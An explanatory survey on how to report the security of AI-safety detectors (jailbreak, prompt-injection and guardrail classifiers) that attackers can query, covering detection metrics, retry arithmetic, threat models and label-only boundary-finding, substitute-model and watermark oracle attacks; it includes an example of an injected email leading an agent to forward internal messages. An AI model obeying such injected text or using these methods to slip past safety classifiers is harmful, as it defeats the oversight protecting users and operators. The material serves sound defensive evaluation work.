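# Reporting the security of detectors that attackers can query and optimize against

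## What a detection rate measures

In AI security, a detector is a filter, classifier or scanner that examines an item and either flags it as an attack (or as harmful) or lets it pass. Operators use detectors to check the prompts that users type, the emails, web pages and documents that a language model retrieves while it works, and the model's answers before they reach anyone. Similar scanners check software packages for malicious code before a developer or an AI coding agent installs them. Detectors are easy to add because they require no change to the language model they protect. Many are themselves small language models trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text.

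Most detectors for language models look for jailbreaks, prompt injections or both. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer wants it to refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, the wording that defeats the refusal, and a payload, the harmful request. A jailbreak is universal if its exploit works with most payloads in a domain, so people can share and reuse the exploit.

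A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, meant to make it act against its user. In an example from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker sends an email whose hidden text tells an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but the agent also forwards the messages. Anthropic runs detectors on the model's inputs and outputs to defend against this. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in Anthropic's coding product a classifier blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take.

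Sellers and researchers usually sum up a detector in one number, the detection rate, which is the share of attacks in a given test that the detector flags. That number depends on the detector, its threshold setting, and the attacks in the test. Attackers can use attacks that were not in the test.

### Two errors and a threshold

A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm over something harmless. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a small test in which a scanner that combines several detectors checked 50 machine-written business documents, 30 of which contained a hidden injection.

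| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with an attack | 22 (caught) | 8 (missed) | 30 |
| Harmless documents | 2 (false alarms) | 18 (correctly passed) | 20 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 22 out of 30, or 73%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. Papers also report precision, the share of flagged items that really were attacks (22 of 24, or 92%); F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.815); and accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision, F1 and accuracy all change with the number of harmless items in the test, even if the detector behaves the same. A security claim therefore needs the detection rate and the false positive rate, which don't depend on that number.

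Detection rates depend on which responses the tester counts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injection detection on web pages, generally excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from its rates. A detector that often returns no readable verdict can therefore still score well, although anyone running it would have to decide what to do with those pages.

Most detectors score each item and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The threshold determines both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items, and a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

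Reducing a detector's false alarms can sharply lower its detection rate. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for AI agents. At its default threshold, PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, caught nearly three quarters of the injected tool outputs but also flagged a fifth of the harmless ones, including a banking tool's confirmation of a password change. Liu then moved the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, and it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. Both detection rates are correct for the same detector and the same attacks. Liu compares detectors at the 1% setting because an agent in use receives far more harmless outputs than injected ones. The results still slightly overstate how well the detectors would perform in use, because Liu chose each threshold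 on the same harmless outputs used in the test, while an operator has to choose it beforehand.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) states that F1 at a fixed threshold measures where the threshold lies, not the quality of detection. The paper favors the AUC, which needs no threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot tell from it how many attacks will get through at a given threshold, so the paper also reports recall at a stated false positive rate.

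### An average over a collection of attacks

Most published detection rates come from static tests, which use attacks collected beforehand without regard to the detector under test. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) specifies with unusual care the threat model of a static test, meaning the attacker's stated goal, knowledge, access and resources. Its attacker draws inputs from a fixed distribution over six types of injection, gets no feedback from the detector, and never changes an input in response to a verdict. Such a test is repeatable and lets two detectors be compared on identical inputs, but Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

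A detection rate depends partly on the mix of attacks in the test, because it is an average over them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* tested the scanner on 30 attacks, six in each of five groups. The scanner caught every attempt to steal data, change the model's role or misuse its tools. It caught three of the six attempts to override the model's instructions, and one of the six attempts to extract the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The published 73% is the mean of these five results. The same scanner would have scored 100% if the test had included only the first three groups, and 17% if it had included only system-prompt extraction. Six attacks per group are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely, but they are enough to show that the mix of attacks affects the overall rate.

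In symbols, let q(a) be the share of attack a in the test, and d(a) the chance that the detector flags it. Then

detection rate = sum over all a of q(a) × d(a).

The tester chooses q. An attacker who wants the system prompt uses only attacks meant to extract it, and picks the wording with the lowest d(a) they can find. The detection rate against this attacker may be anywhere between the published average and zero.

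A confidence interval on a detection rate covers only the uncertainty about further attacks from the same source, in the same proportions. For 22 catches in 30 attacks, a standard 95% interval runs from about 56% to 86%. With 3,000 such attacks, the interval would shrink to a few points, but it still wouldn't show how often the detector would catch an attacker who avoids that source.

### Repeated attempts

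Attackers can also try more than once. Suppose that a detector flags 99% of attacks, and that each fresh variant an attacker writes has a 1% chance of evading it, independently of all the others. The chance that 100 variants all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37%. So at least one of the 100 gets through with a chance of 63%. With 500 variants the chance is 99%. The general formula for k tries, each with success chance p, is

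1 − (1 − p)^k.

Even odds take 69 tries at a detection rate of 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the misses to a tenth therefore costs the attacker ten times as many tries, which is a real obstacle for a person at a keyboard and a small one for a script. (The operator suffers from the same arithmetic, since a 1% false alarm rate on each window of text becomes 98% for a document of 402 windows, as *Defusing Explosive Prompts* works out.)

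This calculation is a good first warning about a "99%" detection rate on a product page, but it is a poor forecast. Real attempts are seldom independent, and the dependence can help either the attacker or the defender.

Near-copies of an attack help the defender because variants that share the feature the detector picks up tend to fail together, however many there are. If the detector always gives the same score to the same text, a hundred identical copies amount to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes this point about best-of-N attacks, in which the attacker draws N samples and keeps the first that succeeds. A success rate for N attempts is meaningful only if randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt, or in the target or its defence, makes the attempts genuinely different.

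Targets also differ in difficulty, which makes the average success rate rise more slowly with retries even when each try is independent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the retry formula against records of jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, success rose with the number of tries as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually rose much more slowly, because a minority of them were very hard. For example, if half of an attacker's goals have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is again 1%. After 100 tries at each goal, the attacker has reached 43% of them instead of 63%, and no number of tries will bring the total above 50%.

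Anthropic's system card contains a real case. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With Anthropic's injection probes switched on, 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had carried that chance independently, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have seen at least one success. In fact 18 did. Within those 18 the attacker succeeded in roughly 4.6% of attempts, and in the other 22 it failed 200 times running. (These figures describe the model and the probes together, so the probes' own miss rate is a different number.)

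The term "attack success rate" is used for both 2.05% and 45% (18 out of 40), because it can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals the attacker achieves within a stated budget. A reader who doesn't know which one a report uses can be wrong by a factor of about 20. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this confusion in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by including the number of attempts in the measure's name. Their success rate at N is the expected share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts works. They let the chance of success per attempt vary between requests, which accounts for unequal difficulty, but they still treat attempts at the same request as independent.

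An attacker who learns from the detector's answers breaks that remaining assumption, this time to the defender's disadvantage. Suppose that evading a detector requires twelve choices of wording, each with two options, and that only one combination works. A random variant then succeeds once in 4,096 tries. But if the detector returns its score, and the score drops a little with every right choice, the attacker can change one choice at a time, keep the change if the score drops and undo it if not. This finds the working combination within 13 queries, whereas 13 random guesses would find it about 0.3% of the time. In real detectors, the effects of wording choices do not separate so neatly, and many detectors grant label-only access, in which the attacker sees only whether an item was flagged. But the retry formula ignores anything the attacker learns between tries, so it can understate a learning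 attacker's chance of success as badly as it overstates a repetitive attacker's.

*BrowseSafe++* records how often an attacker succeeds on the first attempt, before any revision, and how often they succeed on at least one attempt. The gap between the two rates can reflect extra tries as well as learning from feedback. To separate these effects, a tester would need a second run with the same number of attempts and no feedback.

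### Unseen attacks and aimed attacks

A detection rate can fall after publication even if nobody has studied the detector. People may invent new jailbreaks for unrelated reasons, or an operator may use the detector on material that differs from the test set. Statisticians call this distribution shift. A rate can also fall because of an adaptive attack, which somebody designs or tunes against a specific defence after that defence has been finalized. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats the two as separate axes of evaluation, and a test of one cannot replace a test of the other. The rest of the evidence here concerns distribution shift, which can lower a detection rate substantially on its own.

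Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 on the usual test, which uses items held back from each dataset. When Fomin instead withheld each dataset entirely during training and then tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. This is partly because six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless text, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly by recognising the source dataset, without detecting attacks at all. A second classifier, trained to identify the source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time.

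Liu's results for PIGuard have a similar cause. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, compared with the 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its published training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Those inputs did not contain the attack strings in Liu's test, but the strings came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. Familiar wording did not help in an unfamiliar setting. When Liu placed attacks from a third collection inside the records of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with attacks that were new to it.

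A small change in the style of injected text can make a detector miss it. One component of the scanner in *Beyond Pattern Matching* compares short windows of text with their surroundings. It had an F1 of 1.000 in its original test. On the 50 business documents, where the injected sentences kept the same tone as the text around them, it caught none of them, giving an F1 of 0.000.

The broadest comparison of safety filters is Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten publicly available guardrail models, which are language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe, on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections. Young wrote the other 145, many of which set a request in a plausible context such as a corporate security review or a research project. Each model received each prompt once,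 and nobody revised a prompt after seeing a verdict. Young reports the following accuracies for nine of the ten models.

| Guardrail model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on novel prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
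| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

All nine models were less accurate on the novel prompts than on the public ones, and the model that did best on the public prompts lost the most. However, accuracy also depends on the share of harmless prompts, which differed between the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 novel ones. A filter that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the novel set, a drop of more than 30 points with no change in its ability.

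Detection rates can be calculated from Young's overall figures. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged about 91% of the harmful public prompts and about 29% of the harmful novel ones, so its detection rate did fall sharply. LlamaGuard-3-8B flagged about 22% and 19%, respectively. It missed most harmful prompts from both sources, and nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the mix of prompts.

The novel set has other weaknesses. It has 145 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the labels are also disputable. One prompt labeled as an attack asks for a late refund after a death in the family, and a filter is arguably right to let it pass. Young suspects that some models had been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't show whether this or a difference in style or difficulty caused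 the lower detection rates on the novel set. Whatever the cause, the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B is too large for sampling error to explain.

Regular retraining is a fairly good remedy for ordinary drift in attacks. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's attacks, and Piet and colleagues say that it fails against completely novel ones. An attacker who can query the retrained detector can search for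 such novel attacks by testing variants against each new version as soon as it is deployed.

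## What the attacker knows and learns from queries

How many variants an attacker has to try depends on what they know about the detector beforehand and on what they see after each attempt. The same detector may stop an outsider who gets ten tries and fail against someone who has downloaded a copy. A security claim therefore needs a threat model, which describes the attacker the claim covers.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

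In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their guide covers defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, but most of it applies to any detector. They argue that without a threat model, a security claim is either trivially false or impossible to refute. "This scanner stops prompt injection" is trivially false if it covers every attacker, and irrefutable if the seller can dismiss each counterexample as out of scope. An experiment could refute a narrower claim, such as that an attacker with 1,000 label-only queries per goal achieves at most 5% of their goals.

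The attacker's goal determines which errors count. A malware defender may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless programs flagged as malicious. Getting past the detector is also rarely the attacker's whole aim. A disguised jailbreak is useless if the language model behind the filter no longer understands the request.

Capabilities are what the attacker may change and what resources they may use. Image research usually allows the attacker only small changes, measured by a mathematical distance. This makes results comparable, but few real attackers face such a limit. A malware author can rewrite a program completely as long as it still does its damage, and someone writing a prompt injection has similar freedom. Carlini and colleagues ask critics to respect the stated limits too. An attack outside them may show that a defence has little practical use, but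 it doesn't refute the defender's claims.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests detectors that look for images altered to fool a classifier. It uses a three-level scale for how much the attacker knows.

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector is in place.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
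- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector's parameters as well.

What an attacker knows about a detector can make a very large difference. One detector flagged 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker had zero knowledge of it. When the attacker had perfect knowledge, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the images was only about 10% larger.

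Static tests of language-model detectors are close to the zero-knowledge case, in which the attacker does not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum, and do not consider it evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who knows about it.

### Four levels of access

An attacker's knowledge is what they know about the detector at the start, and their access is what they can observe during the attack. An attacker who has read a full description of a detector may still see only its verdicts, while one who knows nothing about the design may receive a score for every query. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports attacks on twelve defences for language models, distinguishes full access, access to scores, and access to the final output alone. An attacker who cannot query the target may still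 have a similar model to practise on.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights | Every parameter and internal value | Calculate how each small change would move the score, and run any number of trials in private |
| Scores | A number for each query | Measure whether a change helped, even if the verdict stayed the same |
| Label-only | Flagged or not flagged | Find the boundary by changing an item until the verdict flips, or train an imitation on the verdicts |
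| A similar model | Nothing from the target | Attack the similar model with full access and hope that the result also works on the target |

Full access lets the attacker calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the score fastest. For an image, one calculation covers every pixel. Text is harder because it consists of separate words, so the attacker can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. An attacker with full access can use those methods too.

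An attacker who sees scores but not weights can estimate the same direction by trial and error. An attacker who sees only labels learns less, because most small changes don't change the verdict. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes two ways around this. The attacker can search along a line for the point where the verdict flips, or train a substitute model on the verdicts and send further queries where the substitute is least certain.

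Practising on a similar model works because an input that fools one model often fools another, even one trained differently and on different data. This is called transfer. In their limited-knowledge tests, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute the same way as the target, but on separate data of similar size and quality. They attacked the substitute with full access, then checked whether the resulting inputs also fooled the target.

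An attacker's access depends on what the system reveals, whatever its operator intended. A visible refusal gives the attacker a label for the query, and an error message that names the category of the violation also hints at which part of the input to change. A refusal can be ambiguous, because the language model may have refused a request that the filter let through, but an attacker can repeat and vary the query to find out which of the two blocked it. An attacker can also learn without any refusal or error message. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a spammer who sends trial emails to their own test account behind the same filter and checks which ones arrive. Similarly, someone planning a prompt injection against another person's AI agent can subscribe to the same product and attack their own inbox first.

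Anyone can get full access to a downloadable detector, and all ten guardrail models in Young's comparison are downloadable. The operator cannot see or limit the attacker's trials on a private copy. If the operator has set a different threshold, the attacker can estimate it with a few queries to the live system. If the operator has trained the detector further, the attacker can still practise on the public version, which is similar.

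### What a defender may keep secret

Cryptographers settled on a rule for this problem long ago. According to Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. An encryption method is public, and its security rests on a short key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow the defender a small secret if it meets two conditions:

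1. The defender can easily replace it if it leaks.
2. An attacker who queries the system cannot extract information about it.

Randomness that the detector draws afresh for each query meets both conditions, provided the threat model lets the attacker know its distribution. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with a fixed random vector added to a model's outputs, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. An attacker can similarly uncover a hidden list of blocked phrases by submitting phrases one at a time. Keeping a detector's weights secret does poorly on at least the first condition, because replacing them means retraining, and attacks on the old version may transfer to the new one.

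Many operators will object that their attackers know far less than a test with full access assumes. Lowd and Meek made the same complaint about earlier research, which had assumed a perfectly informed attacker. They wrote that this is "rarely true in practice" and that real attackers combine prior knowledge, observation and experiment. The objection is sound if the aim is to forecast incidents. A test with full access would overstate the success of attackers who see only a private classifier's verdicts, so its operator has good reason to ask how it holds up against these label-only attackers.

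There is less reason to test only against attackers who know little about the detector, because they can learn more from queries, leaks and published research, and the operator usually can't tell how much they have learned. Nasr and colleagues also want to measure the strength of the defence itself, so they assume an attacker with ample computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptography gets from hard computations.

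If no attack with full access can defeat a detector, then no label-only attack can either, but the reverse does not hold. Testers can't confirm this directly, because they can only try the attacks they think of. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that stop gradient attacks by distorting gradients, but that can be beaten by an attacker who uses only inputs and labels. A test with full access should therefore include label-only methods. Claiming security against label-only attacks alone is still legitimate if the report states that limit and names what has to stay secret for the claim to hold.

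### How yes/no answers reveal a boundary

A simple detector shows how much an attacker can learn from verdicts alone. Suppose that it measures 100 features of an item, each on a continuous scale, multiplies each by a weight, and flags the item if the total exceeds a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ > T.

This is a linear detector. The items whose total is exactly T form its decision boundary, a flat surface that separates flagged items from the rest. The attacker can set the features freely but knows neither the weights nor T.

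They start with an item that passes, whose total is some unknown amount g below the threshold, and raise the first feature while leaving the others alone. At some point the verdict flips. To find that point, they query the middle of the feature's range, keep the half in which the flip must lie, query the middle of that half, and so on. This is called bisection. Ten queries locate the flip to one part in 1,024 of the range, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the flip comes after an increase of t₁, then w₁ × t₁ = g, so

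w₁ = g / t₁.

Doing this for all 100 features takes about 1,000 queries. Some features lower the total when they rise, and some hardly matter, so the attacker also needs a query or two per feature to find which direction, if any, flips the verdict. The attacker never learns g but doesn't need it. If the verdict flips after 2 units of one feature and 3 units of another, the first weighs one and a half times as much as the second. To disguise a real attack, the attacker changes the feature that moves the total most relative to how much the change weakens the attack, and uses about ten more queries to find how far to change it. The attacker makes the first 1,000 queries only once, so each later attack needs only about ten.

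An attacker who already knows the weights needs no queries. If the detector returned the total itself, 101 queries would be enough, one for the starting item and one for each feature. Hiding the score therefore multiplies the number of queries needed by about ten in this example, because a yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and 100 weights at ten bits each make 1,000 bits. Halving the error in every flip point takes only another 100 queries.

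Bisection works here because the features change smoothly and a steady change crosses the boundary only once. Neither condition holds in the earlier example of twelve wording choices. If that detector hides its score, every wrong combination produces the same verdict, so the attacker again has to guess among the 4,096 combinations.

### How many queries evasion takes

Lowd and Meek asked which detectors an attacker can evade efficiently by asking yes/no questions. Their attacker starts with one item that the detector flags and one that it passes, and may query any other item. A cost function measures how much worse a disguised item is than the attack they would ideally send. For a spammer, it might count the words added or altered in the best sales pitch. The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest item that passes:

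MAC = the minimum of a(x) over all items x that the detector passes,

where a(x) is the cost of item x. The attacker wins by finding an item whose cost is within a chosen factor of the MAC. Lowd and Meek call this efficient if the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the detector's description. It may grow with their square or cube, for example, but may not double with each added feature. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole detector.

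For linear detectors with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can efficiently get as close to the minimum as they like, using a more careful version of the bisection above. Bisection doesn't work on the many spam filters whose features are either present or absent, such as words. For these filters, Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. An attacker can still evade such filters with their procedure, which starts from a harmless email that passes and moves it towards the desired spam. Each step undoes one difference between the two emails, or replaces two differences with one, and the procedure keeps the change if the email still passes. If all changes count equally, the final email differs from the desired spam by at most twice the minimum number of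 changes.

Lowd and Meek tried an optimized version of this procedure on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which are two standard ways of choosing the weights. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. The simulated spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training data, or 1,000 random words from the filter's vocabulary. They ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times and report these medians.

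| Words available | Filter | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

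The random words did about as well as the common ones, so the spammer gained little from knowing which words were frequent in the training data. More than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. The medians leave out failed runs, in which the attacker never found a single feature that changed a verdict. These made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Nine thousand trial emails is a lot for one disguised message, but Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse and say that knowledge of spam can greatly reduce the number.

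*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory from flat boundaries to many curved ones. Its results cover detectors for which either the flagged items or the passed items form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball or a cube. These detectors include linear detectors and anomaly detectors that pass everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

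When the flagged region is convex and an item's cost is its total change from the ideal attack across all features, the attacker can search for the minimum cost of evasion by bisection. The items that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal attack, with two corners for each feature, where only that feature differs from the ideal attack. The attacker queries the corners. If the detector flags all of them, it also flags everything inside the diamond because the flagged region is convex, so no item that costs C or less will pass. If a corner passes, the attacker has an evading item at cost C. Either result narrows the range of possible minimum costs, and the attacker then tries a new C within that range.

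With 100 features there are 200 corners. If the attacker initially knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of about 1,000, seven rounds, or at most 1,400 queries, bring them within 10% of it. All they need to know about the boundary's shape is that it encloses a convex region. Mapping such a boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, so evading a detector can be far easier than copying it. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as there are features.

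Other cases are harder. If the passed region is the convex one, the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features that is on the order of ten billion, which is polynomial but hardly practical. If the flagged region is convex and the cost is ordinary straight-line distance, the attacker may need exponentially many queries. To be sure of coming within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum with D features, they need at least

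((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features and a margin of 10%, this comes to about 10³⁷. It drops to about 1.3 million if the attacker accepts twice the minimum cost, and at slightly more than ten times the minimum the 200-corner search is enough again. The huge numbers thus protect mainly against an attacker who insists on a nearly perfect disguise. Most attackers only need one that works.

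All these results assume a detector that never changes and always gives the same verdict on the same item. They also assume the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may get noisy or incomplete answers and may know only some of the features. Real attackers also have to send real objects, so a spammer who wants to query a certain combination of features must first write an email that has it. Both papers leave open how an attacker would fare against a detector that keeps retraining, and neither includes the risk that an operator notices the queries and bans the account.

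Detectors built on language models fit the theory even less well. Their features are internal values that a neural network computes from the text, and changing one word can shift thousands of them. Nothing guarantees a convex region on either side of the boundary. A jailbreak could therefore take more or fewer attempts than the query counts above. The theory does prove that hiding the score is no general protection, and attackers have evaded deployed classifiers using only yes/no answers.

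### Watermark detectors as oracles

Engineers of digital watermarks ran into the same problem in the late 1990s. A watermark is a faint pattern in an image or recording that people don't notice but a detector can find, for example to prove ownership or stop a player from making copies. The detector has to contain the secret pattern, and in many business plans the public would have access to it. Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk asked in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998) whether someone could deduce the secret from the behaviour of a black-box detector, and how much work it would take. Cox and Linnartz studied the related attack in which someone repeatedly alters a marked image until the detector no longer finds the mark. Watermark researchers call this an oracle attack, because the attacker relies on the detector's yes-or-no answers.

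The simplest watermarks use exactly the linear detector described above. The owner adds a random pattern to the pixels. To find it, the detector multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value at that position, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The pixels are the features and the pattern is the list of weights. At ten queries per pixel, an attacker needs about 164,000 queries to recover the pattern from a small image of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker can then remove the pattern cleanly or add it to other images to forge the watermark.

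A 2006 post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker explains that an attacker who cannot take apart a device containing a detector can still use it to test which files carry a detectable mark. The post's author and colleagues had used such an oracle to analyse the watermarks of the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music-industry project. The post concludes that watermarks work best when their location is secret and no publicly available device contains a detector.

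Researchers on machine learning and on watermarks developed these attacks separately for years. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, showed that both fields were solving one optimization problem:

minimize d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y.

Here x is the original item, t the change to it, d(t) the size of that change, f the detector's verdict and y the verdict the attacker wants. A method that uses only verdicts can therefore work against both watermark detectors and machine-learning detectors. The main difference is that a watermark designer can choose the shape of the decision boundary, as long as the detector still finds the mark reliably, whereas a machine-learning detector has to fit its boundary to the data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, Quiring and Rieck (2018) applied a machine-learning attack to watermarks. They trained a neural network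 on marked images to imitate a watermark detector, then used the network to remove the marks.

Defences can also move between the fields. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring and colleagues protected a watermark detector with a check for implausible images, an idea from machine learning. They attacked it on 50 photographs with a method that estimates the slope and curvature of the detector's decision boundary from yes/no answers. Many of the attack's queries did not look like ordinary versions of the photograph, and the detector answered those at random. With a well-chosen setting for the check, the attack ruined the picture while the watermark stayed detectable. With a looser setting the attack worked again, and a tighter one risked false alarms on ordinary edited copies. The attack was an existing one that did not try to keep its queries plausible, so the experiment does not show how well the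 check would work against an attacker who knew about it.

Watermark researchers had also learned to look for suspicious series of queries, since an attacker searching for the boundary sends unusually many items close to it. Quiring and colleagues recommend the same for online machine-learning services. This monitoring works only if the detector runs on the operator's own machines, because the operator cannot see the queries an attacker makes to a private copy.

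## What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack, as defined earlier, is one designed or tuned against a specific defence after the defender has finalised it. Whether an attack is adaptive doesn't depend on how much access the attacker has to the defence. A spammer can adapt to a filter by seeing only which test emails arrive. A researcher who has a detector's weights may still run a standard attack without looking at them.

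Let s(a, f) be the success rate of attack a against defence f. A defender needs to know the highest success rate that any attack within the threat model can reach:

vulnerability of f = maximum of s(a, f) over all permitted attacks a.

Testers can rarely compute this maximum. Each attack they try gives one value of s(a, f), which is a lower bound on the maximum. In a static test, a is chosen before f, so the result may be far below the maximum. In an adaptive test, someone who knows f searches for the maximum.

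Even a strong attack is adaptive only if the tester tailors it to the defence. The best published attack performed well on other models, and its developers chose its settings, such as the number and size of its search steps, for those models. Carlini and colleagues warn that even a state-of-the-art attack may do poorly or fail outright against a new defence if the tester keeps the attack's default settings.

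A large collection of attacks may contain many near-copies. Two standard attacks on image classifiers, for example, differ only in whether the search starts from a random point, so running both adds little. Even a varied collection is not adaptive, because somebody picked its attacks without regard to the detector, and that includes attacks that were adaptive against earlier defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers often reuse an attack tailored to an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. The paper also offers an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which holds that for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a filter that blocked exactly the prompts in a published test set would score 100% on that set.

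Off-the-shelf search methods are a borderline case. A standard program can query a detector and keep the changes that lower the detector's score. This tailors each input to that detector, although nobody designed the program for it. Sometimes this is enough to evade the detector. When it isn't, an adaptive attacker finds out why and changes the method. A tester who stops after the program fails has measured only how well one program works against one defence.

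### Ten detectors in 2017

The clearest evidence of what adaptation does comes from image classifiers. Researchers had failed to build classifiers that labeled adversarial examples correctly, so some tried to detect and reject the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, some ran statistical tests on the image or the classifier's internal values, and some blurred the image or added noise to see whether the label changed.

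They tested the detectors against the zero-knowledge, perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers described above. Even against a strong attack that ignored the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. An attacker with perfect knowledge could evade all ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

An attack can need very little change to become adaptive, as it did against the detector that caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when attackers didn't know about it and none when they did. Its developers had retrained the digit classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". Carlini and Wagner ran their existing attack on the retrained network instead of the original. The attack looked for an image that the network would label as a particular wrong digit, and such an image is by definition not in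 the eleventh class.

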